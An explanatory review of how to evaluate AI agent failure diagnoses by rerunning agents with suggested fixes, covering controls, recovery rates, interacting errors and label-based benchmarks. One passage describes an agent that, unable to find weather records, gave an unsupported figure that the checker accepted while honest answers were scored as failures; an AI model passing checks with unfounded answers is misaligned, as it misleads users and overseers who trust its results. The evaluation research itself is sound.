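# Closed-loop evaluation of agent failure diagnoses: testing whether the suggested fixes raise task success

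## What a failure diagnosis is and how a closed-loop test works

Closed-loop evaluation tests tools that explain why AI agents fail. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and using each result to choose the next step. When an agent fails, a diagnostic tool can read the record of the attempt, point to the step that went wrong and suggest a change. An experimenter then makes that change, runs the agent again and measures whether it succeeds more often than it would have without the diagnosis. Most of the difficulty is in that comparison, because agents quite often succeed on a second attempt without any diagnosis.

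### A small failure

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles returns. A customer wants a refund on headphones bought forty days ago. The agent looks up the order (step 1), searches the shop's help pages for the refund policy (step 2), opens the first result (step 3), reads that refunds close after thirty days, and refuses the refund (step 4). But that page is two years old. The shop now allows sixty days, and the current page is the second search result.

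A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the step-by-step record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) treats the trajectory as the main resource for debugging, because many agent failures are visible nowhere else. In the shop example, nothing crashed, but the customer received a polite, well-formed reply that was wrong.

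The checker is the procedure that decides whether a run failed. Here it could be a program that looks in the order database for a refund of the right amount. Huo and colleagues point out that checking is often harder than this, because an agent may give different but equally acceptable answers to the same request. Some benchmarks partly avoid this problem by inspecting the state in which the agent leaves the system. Every success rate in a closed-loop test is calculated from the checker's results, so the test can be no more reliable than its checker.

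An attribution method is a tool, usually another language model, that reads a failed run and names the agent, step or component responsible. Its output, the diagnosis, gives a location ("step 3"), usually a cause ("the agent opened an outdated policy page"), and often a suggested fix ("open the most recent version"). In a multi-agent system, where several agents work together, the location includes the agent at fault as well as the step.

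The fix is the change someone makes in response to the diagnosis, and one diagnosis allows several fixes. The shop's developers could give the agent a hint about old pages and restart the task. They could go back to step 3 and replace the action there. Or they could permanently remove the old page from the search index, which is the only one of these changes that would help the next customer.

### From diagnosis to second run

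Developers diagnose failures so that they can repair the system. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual cycle, in which developers run the system on a benchmark, work out by hand which component caused the failures, change it, and repeat. Finding the cause by hand is slow. For the Who&When dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and step at fault. An automatic method would save that labour, provided its answers lead to repairs that work. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution has limited practical value for a system that cannot act on the result.

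A diagnosis's actionability is how much acting on it raises the chance of success, which is separate from whether the diagnosis is correct. "Step 3 opened an outdated page" is a correct diagnosis, but it wouldn't help if the shop had never published the new policy. A wrong diagnosis can still help. If the agent were falsely told that it had misread the order date, and advised to check all dates again, it might well notice the date on the policy page. According to Huo and colleagues, a vague diagnosis gives the agent too little to work with on a retry, but a very specific one may not apply to related failures.

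The loop itself has four stages:

1. The experimenter collects failed runs.
2. An attribution method diagnoses each of them.
3. The experimenter, or another language model, turns the diagnosis into a fix and applies it.
4. The agent runs again, and the experimenter compares its success rate with that of a control, in which the agent also runs again but without the diagnosis.

The first stage is to resume a run in the middle, which requires restoring everything up to the step of the fix (the prefix), including open web pages, files and whatever the agents had in memory. In *DoVer*, a study of debugging by intervention, Ming Ma, Jue Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the published Who&When logs did not contain enough information to do this, so they had to collect new failures.

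The fourth stage needs a control because some failed runs succeed when simply repeated. In the shop example, if the agent picks between the two search results more or less at random, about half of its failures would disappear when the developers ran the task again. An attribution method that blamed every failure on the tone of the agent's greeting would therefore appear to repair half of them. The share of failed runs that succeed when attempted again under some condition is the recovery rate for that condition. However high the recovery rate with a suggested fix is, it supports the diagnosis only if it exceeds the control's recovery rate.

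The definition that Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators implies a closed-loop test. They call a mistake decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. This is a claim about what would happen in a second run, but the annotators had to judge it by reading. For the same reason, Ming Ma and colleagues regard any diagnosis drawn from a log alone as an untested hypothesis until someone executes the change.

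### An experiment from September 2025

Guoqing Ma, Jia Zhu and colleagues (2025) made one of the early attempts to close the loop in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. The paper mainly presents a new attribution method. To find the agent at fault, the method builds a graph of which steps fed into which others, then scores each agent by its Shapley value (a measure from game theory of how much a member adds, on average, across all possible sub-teams) and by the improvement expected if that agent had performed normally. It calculates this improvement without rerunning the task. A later stage ranks the individual steps, partly by the estimated benefit of correcting each one.

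One test of whether such diagnoses were useful started with 50 failed runs from Who&When. For each run, the diagnosis method wrote a report explaining the failure, for example that the web-browsing agent failed at step 3 because its instruction was ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the report to write a repair. In the example given, it changed a vague instruction to search for Oscar-winning films into one that asked for those of 2023. The system then ran again from the repaired step. The results were compared with a baseline and with a "random repair", which made a random change to the run.

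| Type of failure | Baseline | Random repair | Guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt failures | 12.5% | 15.2% | 35.4% |
| Tool failures | 18.2% | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| Overall | 15.4% | 18.3% | 37.8% |

Guoqing Ma and colleagues concluded that the gain came from accurate guidance and not from intervention alone. The table appears to support this. Random changes had almost no effect, guided changes more than doubled the success rate, and the pattern was the same for both types of failure. The study also included a control for intervention, which much of the surrounding work lacked. But what each column measures weakens the support for their conclusion.

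The baseline is the oddest of the three. The paper describes it as the original, uncorrected success rate, but Who&When contains only failed runs, so the original success rate of any 50 of them is zero. Later papers treat it as zero too. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has no successes among its original runs by construction, and *CausalFlow* (2026) defines the repair rate of the unrepaired system as zero. The 15.4% most likely comes from running the tasks again with nothing changed. That figure is plausible, since 5 of the 57 tasks behind one part of Who&When (9%) succeeded without a diagnosis when Ming Ma and colleagues reran them. If so, the baseline measures spontaneous recovery (success on a new attempt that needed no diagnosis) and is perhaps the most useful number in the table. If it came instead from a wider set of tasks, including ones the systems could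 already do, then the baseline and the guided repairs describe different populations and the difference between them means very little.

That difference of 22.4 percentage points appears in the paper's abstract as a boost to "overall task success rates", but it applies only to failed runs. If a system already solves 60 of 100 tasks and recovers an extra 22.4% of the other 40, it solves about 69 tasks in total.

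The arithmetic in the overall row is also odd. Each entry is the plain average of the two entries above it, which is correct only if the sample held equal numbers of prompt failures and tool failures, and the paper gives neither number. A result of 37.8% is also impossible for 50 single runs, since it would require 18.9 successes. The paper describes all its results as means of five independent runs, but five runs of 50 make 250, which cannot produce 37.8% either (94 successes make 37.6%, and 95 make 38.0%), and this table lacks the standard deviations that should accompany such means.

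Without them, readers have to guess at the uncertainty. If we treat each figure as coming from 50 single runs, the 95% interval is roughly 26% to 52% for guided repair, which scored 37.8%, and 10% to 31% for random repair. The gap is 19.5 points, with an interval of about 2 to 37 points if we treat the two as separate samples. Guided repair therefore probably did beat random repair, but the margin could be trivial or very large. The 2.9-point difference between random repair and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

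Random repair is described in a single phrase, which doesn't specify whether GPT-4o also wrote the random changes, whether they were made at the same step as the guided ones, or whether they were harmless. A random edit can ruin a run that would otherwise have recovered, which would make guided repair look better by comparison. Guided repair also had several advantages: a location, an explanation, and a capable model rewriting the instruction. A more useful comparison would have GPT-4o improve the same step without any diagnosis, or with a diagnosis from a simpler existing method. One such method, showing GPT-4o the whole log in a single prompt, named the responsible agent correctly in 54.3% of the algorithm-generated systems in Who&When, against 48.5% for the new method, though the new method was much better at finding the step.

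The diagnoser was better but still unreliable. Judged against the human labels, it found the right step in 36.2% of failures from the algorithm-generated systems and 18.2% of those from the hand-built system. Most of its diagnoses therefore probably pointed to steps the annotators had not chosen, yet the repairs helped. Perhaps a near miss is good enough, or the labels are wrong, or GPT-4o made much of the repair without relying on the diagnosis. Comparing repair success between diagnoses that matched the label and those that did not would have helped distinguish these explanations.

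The attribution method may also have been trained or tuned on some of the 50 failures. Its developers used 80% of Who&When's 184 runs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves about 18 test runs. If the repair experiment used the same split, more than half of the 50 failures must have come from the training or validation data, and the method's diagnoses of those runs could be better than its diagnoses of new failures.

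Finally, it is hard to tell how the systems were rerun. The body of the paper describes re-execution from the repaired step, but the abstract refers to "counterfactual simulations". According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced a rival dataset, the Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and restarting a web-browsing run from such a log would mean reconstructing much of its state. The account of the experiment gives no procedure for doing this. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, describes the attribution method as working on static logs without re-execution, which is a fair description of the diagnosis stage. If the validation stage also worked this way, 37.8% would be a success rate predicted by a model rather than measured by rerunning the tasks.

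The absolute numbers come from agents built on GPT-4o and are now mostly of historical interest, but three doubts remain. First, the agents might have recovered anyway. When Yang and colleagues gave agents only a generic note to try again, 28 of 36 failed runs succeeded on one benchmark and 2 of 29 on another, so the recovery rate varies widely with the tasks. Second, any intervention might have worked as well as the diagnosis. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), an analysis of 536 failed runs, attributes most of the repairs made by whole-task methods to the fresh attempt, and warns that a repaired run does not prove that anyone identified the original failure. Third, the fix might not help on other tasks. Adding "2023" to a search for Oscar-winning films repairs one run, but the shop with the outdated refund page would want to know whether a fix also helps the next customer.

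## The quantity a closed-loop test should estimate

The effect of a diagnosis on a failed run is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(success with the fix) − P(success without the fix)

Both describe the same failed run, continued by the same agent with the same tools and step limit. Suppose the shop's agent, sent back to its search results, grants the refund in 90% of attempts with a hint about outdated pages and in 50% without it. The diagnosis, delivered as that hint, then has an effect of 40 percentage points. A different fix based on the same diagnosis could have a larger or smaller effect.

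The run without the fix should restart at the same step as the run with it. As *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains, an agent that resumes from an early step makes all its later decisions again, including the one that went wrong, so restarting from a harmless step can be enough to make the run succeed. If the run without the fix restarted later, it would have fewer chances to recover, and the resulting difference in success would be mistaken for an effect of the fix.

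### Why only averages are observable

If the agent grants the refund in a single rerun with the hint, we can't tell whether it would have done so without the hint. Running it once more without the hint doesn't settle this, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Lowering the randomness doesn't always help. In one case from *Repair or Resample?*, three attempts resumed from identical prefixes with the model's randomness setting at zero and produced three different answers, none supported by evidence.

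Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate claims about one particular path from claims about the distribution of outcomes. To show what would have happened on one path, an experimenter has to replay the run with the same random draws, which may be impossible with a model hosted by another company. Testing a claim about the distribution requires repeated continuations with and without the change. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, could measure exact effects in single runs of a simulated payment system, but only because fixed procedures made the decisions instead of a language model.

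The repetition can come from many continuations of one failure or from many failures with one pair of continuations each. With 200 failures, running one continuation with the fix and one without for each would give a reasonable estimate of the average effect but almost no information about any particular failure. An average gain of 20 points could mean that the fix raised every run's chance of success by 20 points, or that it turned certain failure into certain success in a fifth of the runs and had no effect on the rest.

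Comparing the new run with the recorded one, without a control, gives only the raw recovery rate, because the recorded outcome of a failed run is always zero. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey, defines a step's contribution as the change in outcome when a baseline action replaces that step. It rightly ranks rerunning the agent as better evidence than progress scores or tracing where information went.

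### One failure, many failures and future tasks

The narrowest quantity to estimate is the effect of a suggested fix on one recorded failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example from a simulated online retailer, where an agent failed a compensation task because its email to the customer lacked required content. Thirteen models each read the run and proposed one replacement action, and the agent continued five times from each proposal. Nine of the models proposed a better email at step 43. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five when the agent repeated its original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three in five when the refund stayed the same. The estimated effect of a diagnosis on this one failure ranged from +80 to −60 percentage points,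 although five continuations give only a rough estimate.

Most studies estimate the average recovery over a set of failures. This is the right quantity for comparing attribution methods, but it may describe few individual failures well. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retried 181 failed attempts by a coding agent to repair real bugs in Python projects. Each attempt had a plain retry and retries under four other conditions, in which the agent also received some record of the earlier attempt. The agent recovered in 30% to 40% of cases, depending on the condition, but 63 of the failures recovered under none of the five conditions and 17 under all five. The average therefore depends heavily on which failures are in the set.

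Developers usually care most about a third target, the agent's performance on future tasks, which a hint for a single run cannot improve. Measuring it requires tasks that played no part in finding the fix, including tasks the agent can already do, since a lasting change could make it fail them. Apparent regressions also need a control, because an agent can fail a task it solved earlier even if nothing has changed. When *Repair or Resample?* reran 54 successful runs three times each with no changes, 39 of them failed at least once. A developer who had changed a prompt before the reruns might have wrongly blamed it for all 39.

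### From recovery rate to overall accuracy

If developers apply a fix only to failed runs, a system with accuracy *a* and recovery rate *r* reaches an accuracy of *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. The gain due to the diagnosis is only (1 − *a*) times the difference between the recovery rates with and without the fix when failed runs are retried.

*CausalFlow* repairs failed runs by replacing individual steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its agent solved 989 of 1,319 problems (75.0%), and the method then repaired 173 of the 330 failures. This 52.4% recovery rate raised overall accuracy by 13.1 points, to 88.1%, the same score the model achieved when it simply answered the questions directly. The repairs only made up for the accuracy that the agent lost by writing its reasoning in the structured format that the method requires. The recoveries on this benchmark were also a model's predictions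 of what would happen after the repair, and were not checked by re-execution.

The formula also assumes that someone knows which runs failed. A benchmark's checker compares runs with known answers, but a shop often learns of a wrongly refused refund only when the customer complains. If the fix has to be applied to every run, the estimate must also include its harm to successful runs.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) measured how correcting an erroneous step affects both failed and successful runs. They took 50 of each from seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, restored each run to a step containing an error, and let it continue with either the original step or a corrected one. For the agent system MetaGPT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correction raised the recovery rate among failed runs from 1.0% to 47.2% but lowered the success rate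 among originally successful runs from 98.0% to 91.7%.

If these rates held for a system with 60% accuracy, correcting every run would add about 18.5 points by fixing failed runs and lose 3.8 points by breaking successful ones, for a net gain of 14.7. For a system with 95% accuracy, the same corrections would lower accuracy by 3.7 points, because there would be few failures to fix and many successes to break. The gains and losses cancel out at 88% accuracy. The 6.3-point loss among successes comes from only 50 runs and could be partly due to chance, but the calculation shows why a high recovery rate among failures doesn't guarantee a better agent.

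### Failed runs include unlucky ones

Every closed-loop test begins by selecting runs that failed, and some of those tasks can succeed on a second attempt without any fix. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success at each attempt on 500 tasks and a 10% chance on another 500. The experimenter runs each task once and keeps the failures.

| | Easier tasks (80%) | Harder tasks (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
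| Tasks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures on the first run | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Recover on one plain retry | 80 | 45 | 125 (22.7%) |
| Recover within three plain retries | 99 | 122 | 221 (40.2%) |

Without any diagnosis, the agent succeeds on 22.7% of the failed tasks with one retry and 40.2% within three. Most of the single-retry recoveries come from easier tasks on which the agent had been unlucky, which is an example of regression to the mean.

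A control needs the same number of attempts as the method, as well as the same mix of tasks. If a method makes three attempts and reports whether any of them worked, its control should also get three. *CausalFlow* calls a step responsible if the best of three replacements leads to success, and it tests many steps in each run. If runs succeeded 20% of the time after a worthless replacement, at least one of three such runs would succeed 49% of the time.

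Stricter selection of failures lowers spontaneous recovery but does not always make it negligible. If the experimenter reran the 550 failures and kept only the 425 that failed again, 13.3% of those would succeed on the next attempt. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that their agents tended to repeat. When they restarted these runs at random steps with the agent's own original action, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded.

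The coding study by Ye and colleagues shows the same pattern in real data. The agent repaired the bug in 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. About 60% of the failures would also have succeeded on a plain retry if every bug had been equally difficult, and none would have if every failure had been permanent. In fact, 29.8% did, which indicates a mixture of unlucky attempts and bugs the agent could rarely fix. A larger model solved 81% on the first attempt. It had fewer failures, but a larger share of them were bad luck, since 43.5% recovered on a plain retry.

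There is no standard recovery rate that an experimenter could subtract instead of running a control. Across the seven combinations that Huang and colleagues tested, the recovery rate without any correction ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. In *Repair or Resample?*, plain reruns of difficult web tasks repaired only 6.9% of failures with three attempts.

### Inferring the cause from the repair

Even a large effect in a controlled test doesn't show that the diagnosis identified the cause of the failure. Telling the shop's agent to approve the refund would repair the run even if the diagnosis was that its greeting had the wrong tone. A fix can also help the agent avoid an error without correcting it, for example by sending it to a colleague who knows the current policy.

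Some runs pass the checker with the original problem still in place. One task in *Repair or Resample?* asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents could not extract the weather records from the web pages they visited. On a plain rerun, the system still didn't find the records. It answered 30%, acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. When two other methods gave the agents feedback on their failed answer, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, and the checker counted those honest answers as failures.

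The corrections that Huang and colleagues tested are harder to interpret. They chose errors that a language model had judged not to decide the outcome on their own, yet correcting them raised recovery by 23 to 46 points in four of the seven combinations. Many of those judgements may have been wrong, or the corrections may have done more than remove an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and it is more capable than the models that ran most of the agents. When it rewrites a step in a multiple-choice problem, it may simply solve the problem. The control kept the agent's own step, so it can't separate the effect of removing the error from the effect of adding a more capable model's work.

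Canale and Soulis therefore make a narrower claim for their own test. A diagnosis scores well if it leads to an effective intervention, whether or not that intervention targets the earliest cause of the failure. This is enough for a developer who only wants the run to succeed, but not for one who wants to know which component to rebuild.

It is also unsafe to infer from a failed fix that the diagnosis was wrong. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the agent wrote itself a lesson after each failure, and in 87% of these lessons the first file listed was one that the real bug fix had changed. Yet 37.6% of the retries with such a lesson succeeded, compared with 34.8% when the first file was wrong. Naming the right file helped little when the agent still had to work out the right change.

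An agent may also ignore the fix or be unable to carry it out. Ming Ma and colleagues allowed for this by running each intervention three times and asking a language model whether the agent had followed it. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if at least two runs followed the instruction but neither succeeded nor made much progress towards the goal. Between 29% and 67% of the interventions, depending on the dataset, were inconclusive because they met neither these criteria nor those for partial success.

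In one inconclusive case, the agent needed a research paper linked at the bottom of a news article. The fix told the browsing agent to jump to the end of the page, but it had no tool to do that and scrolled down only one screen. After Ming Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, the system could solve three previously inconclusive cases, so it would have been a mistake to score their diagnoses as wrong.

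Their other two labels can be wrong. If an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding anyway, it will succeed at least twice in three runs 22% of the time, which is enough to "validate" a worthless diagnosis. The risk was probably smaller on the Who&When tasks, since only about 9% of them succeeded when run afresh. If every task had that success rate, a worthless diagnosis would be validated about 2% of the time. The "refuted" label is convincing when the log shows that the diagnosis is wrong, as when the fix was to open a file that the agent had already opened. But a correct diagnosis could also be labeled "refuted" if a second error made the run fail.

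### When two errors interact

Suppose the shop's agent opens the outdated page, which allows refunds for thirty days, and also misreads the order date, placing the headphone purchase seventy days ago instead of forty. If the developers correct only the page, the agent applies the sixty-day limit but still refuses the refund because it counts seventy days. If they correct only the date, it refuses because forty days exceeds the page's thirty-day limit. Each correction alone has an effect of zero, although both errors are real and correcting both lets the refund go through.

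In a different failure, the outdated page shows its date at the top, but the agent overlooks it. The refund would go through if the agent opened the current page, or if it noticed the date and went back. Either correction is enough, and there is no reason to say that one rather than the other fixes "the" cause.

Definitions based on a single decisive step work badly in both situations. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) applies the same single-correction test as Zhang and colleagues, and calls the earliest step that passes it decisive. No step passes for the agent that misread the date, while two steps pass for the agent that overlooked the date on the page, and the definition picks the earlier one by convention. *DCFA* (2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction can repair, which selects the correction that reduces the failure most. This helps if the outcome has degrees, such as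 the amount of money lost. If the outcome is only pass or fail, neither correction alone reduces the failure, so the rule can't rank them.

Human experts have the same difficulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently annotated 289 failed runs and disagreed about which steps were at fault in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement may be annotation error. But one expert may expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, and both can be right about what would have repaired the run.

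Sharma tested interacting errors by planting faults in the delivery of simulated payment messages, such as a confirmation that never arrived. In 126 episodes, two faults caused a loss only in combination, and repairing one fault at a time always identified a true cause. In another 70, either fault alone was enough to cause the loss, so every single repair scored zero and the method never identified a true cause. Among episodes generated without planted faults, 5.6% of those with losses due to message faults had this all-zero pattern. That rate comes from one simulator and is weak evidence about language-model agents, but the scoring failure follows from arithmetic and would occur in any system where either fault alone is enough to cause the loss.

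### Sharing the credit

Guoqing Ma and colleagues used Shapley values to score agents. Shapley values can also divide responsibility among interacting errors. Each error's share is the amount it adds to the probability of failure, averaged over every order in which the errors could be introduced.

Shah applied this to an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each time the agent redoes one of those steps, it has a 30% chance of repeating the error. The run therefore fails 9% of the time if the agent redoes both steps (0.3 × 0.3), 30% of the time if it redoes one and the other error stays in place, and every time if both errors stay. Keeping the first error in place raises the failure rate by 21 points, and keeping the second raises it by another 70. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each error a share of 45.5 points, and the two shares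 add up to the full rise of 91 points.

Shah's program estimated these values from repeated runs, assigning shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to the irrelevant third step. Testing each error while leaving the other in place would instead have assigned 70 points to each, or 140 in total, which is more than the total to be explained.

Equal shares are a fair division of responsibility, but they are a poor guide to repair. The table assumes that a correction always removes its error:

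| | Either error alone causes failure | Failure needs both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the first error only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Correct the second error only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Correct both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shapley share of each error | One half | One half |

The two columns have identical shares, but in one a developer has to make both corrections, while in the other either correction is enough. A closed-loop test that applies the corrections separately and together would show this difference.

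Another difficulty, specific to agents, is that calculating the shares means keeping some steps exactly as they were while the agent redoes others, and the combinations may make no sense. For example, the shop's agent would hardly ever read the current sixty-day policy and then refuse the refund by citing thirty days, yet the shares of blame would depend partly on such runs.

The number of reruns needed rises quickly with the length of the run. A run of 20 steps has more than a million subsets of steps to keep or redo, and each subset needs several continuations because the outcomes are random. Shah therefore samples random orders of steps instead of testing every subset. Even so, explaining one failure with 50 orders of 20 steps and 10 continuations per step would take about 10,000 reruns.

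A developer who wants a repair can search for the smallest set of corrections that together fix the failure. In Sharma's planted episodes, this search took 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for Shapley values, and repairing the faults it found removed all the loss caused by message faults. Repairing the fault that single tests ranked highest removed 82.4% of that loss. The replays were deterministic, so each set of corrections needed only one. With a language model, each test would need repeated continuations, and a search that stopped at the first success could mistake a lucky rerun for a repair.

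## Scoring diagnoses against human labels

Most studies of attribution methods score them against human labels instead of rerunning the agent. Annotators read each failed run and mark the step at fault, and a method scores a point whenever it picks the same step. Once the labels exist, anyone can score a new method without running an agent. But a method tuned to these labels may learn to pick the steps annotators blame, even when those steps had little effect on the outcome.

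### What annotators mark

The Who&When labels mark the earliest decisive error, the first step whose correction alone would have saved the run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this as

t* = min { t : Z(run continued from a corrected step t) = 1 }

where Z is the checker's verdict and 1 means success. The annotators who judged this for Zhang and colleagues read the logs separately and settled their differences by discussion. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

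Other datasets label a different step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the first mistake, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led it away from a solution. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of web agents, uses the first fatal step, after which nobody could complete the task in the remaining steps.

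These definitions can point to three different steps in the online shop's failed refund. A better search at step 2 would have put the current policy first, so that search is arguably the earliest decisive error. If the search results showed each page's date, the first mistake was opening the outdated page at step 3. The first fatal step was the refusal at step 4, because until then the agent could still have gone back. Even under one definition, reading the recorded run may not be enough to identify the step. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable only in the sense that the agent did not recover from it in the recorded run.

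### Scores in 2026

In the original tests on Who&When, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Step scores have since risen a good deal, as these results from Jin and colleagues show:

| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
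| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast is a small network trained to identify the labelled step from a larger language model's internal activations as that model reads the run. GPT-5.5 scored 45.2% on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Such figures are hard to compare because prompts differ. Ming Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the hand-built systems from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' instructions.

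The much higher scores on *Who&When Pro* come from a different kind of label. Jiale Liu, Huajun Xi and colleagues (2026) created 12,326 failed runs for *Who&When Pro* by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, and they labeled the step where they inserted it. Guibin Zhang, Junhao Wang and colleagues (2026) also planted faults for *AgenTracer*, and used replays to label existing failures. These labels have stronger causal evidence behind them than a reader's opinion, because the original run succeeded without the error. They can still be wrong, since an agent that succeeded once may fail on a rerun for unrelated reasons.

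Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in coding runs by altering the recorded links between steps, a simple rule that looked for traces of the alteration found every fault. They concluded that interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing how the labels were made and testing for shortcuts. ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other runs from Who&When Pro, so some of that score may reflect having learned what planted errors look like.

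### Where readers disagree

Ming Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When failures on tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, for three reasons that sometimes occurred together:

- **Several attempts in one run (9 cases).** The agents made a plan, failed, and made another, with a separate error in each attempt. In one run they first scrolled through a website to find a page and later tried its calendar. Correcting either attempt might have been enough.
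- **Shared fault (5 cases).** In the same run, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- **No visible error (7 cases).** The reviewers found nothing clearly wrong at the labelled step.

GPT-4o matched the label in 44% of the 15 clear cases and 24% of the uncertain ones. GPT-5 matched it in 53% and 7%. Incorrect labels would produce this pattern, because being more capable doesn't help a model match a wrong label. But the groups are small, and clear errors are easier to find regardless of label quality. The reviewers also compared the labels with the models' answers, which may have influenced which labels they doubted.

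A diagnosis that names the wrong step is often close to right. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that many of the steps GPT-5.1 named incorrectly came later in the same chain of events as the labelled step, such as the step where the agent submitted an answer based on the earlier error.

One response is to keep the disagreement in the data, as In and colleagues did for their benchmark MP-Bench. Three experts marked steps, explained each mark and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. A model has to rank the steps, and its score (from 0 to 1) is higher if it puts the steps that most experts marked near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on automatically generated systems, against 0.31.

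The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underestimated models because they accepted only one answer. This is probably partly right, but a ranking also gives credit for partial matches, which would raise scores anyway. A high score still shows only that the model's diagnoses agree with the experts'.

A stricter definition can increase agreement between annotators. When two annotators applied Rahman and colleagues' definition of a first mistake, their agreement on the step reached 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best language model found that step in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A first mistake often isn't decisive, since the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one.

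### The last-step shortcut

A method can sometimes score well without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In three of its five groups of failures, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, beating every other method tested.

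The labeling method explains this result. For each failure, a program looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, for example by handing the customer to a human. By convention, these runs were labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Among failures with a verified decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

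Competent readers scored poorly because of the same convention. A language model matched 41% of the labels in one airline group, then 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step.

They propose reporting a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best rule based on position alone. The best such rule scores 96% on the shop failures, so a method with 90% accuracy there would have a lift of −6 points. Position rules do much worse on Who&When, where the best ones score 16% on the algorithm-generated systems and 12% on the hand-built ones. The highest published accuracy that Naagarajan and Streif list for the algorithm-generated part is 51.6%, a lift of about 36 points. Some methods therefore extract information from the runs, but lift still measures agreement with the labels.

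### Measuring where a run is lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared labels with the results of reruns. Their central quantity is the prefix value, the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t of a recorded run:

V(t) = P(success | the first t steps as recorded, with the remaining step limit)

Before the first step, the prefix value V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. Suppose the shop's agent has a 50% chance of granting the refund after its search at step 2. When it opens the outdated page at step 3, V drops by 40 points. The remaining chance is 10% because the agent occasionally notices the date. When it refuses the refund at step 4, V drops by the last 10 points. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop decisive. Their point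 of no return is the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%.

They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check the repair. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B and could take up to 100 steps. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. They took failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, since there is little to locate in runs of tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves. After discarding runs they could not reproduce exactly, they built curves for 47 failures. Each curve began with eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), and they added more where the value seemed to fall. The average curve took 331 continuations. They built another 60 curves for an agent with a smaller model.

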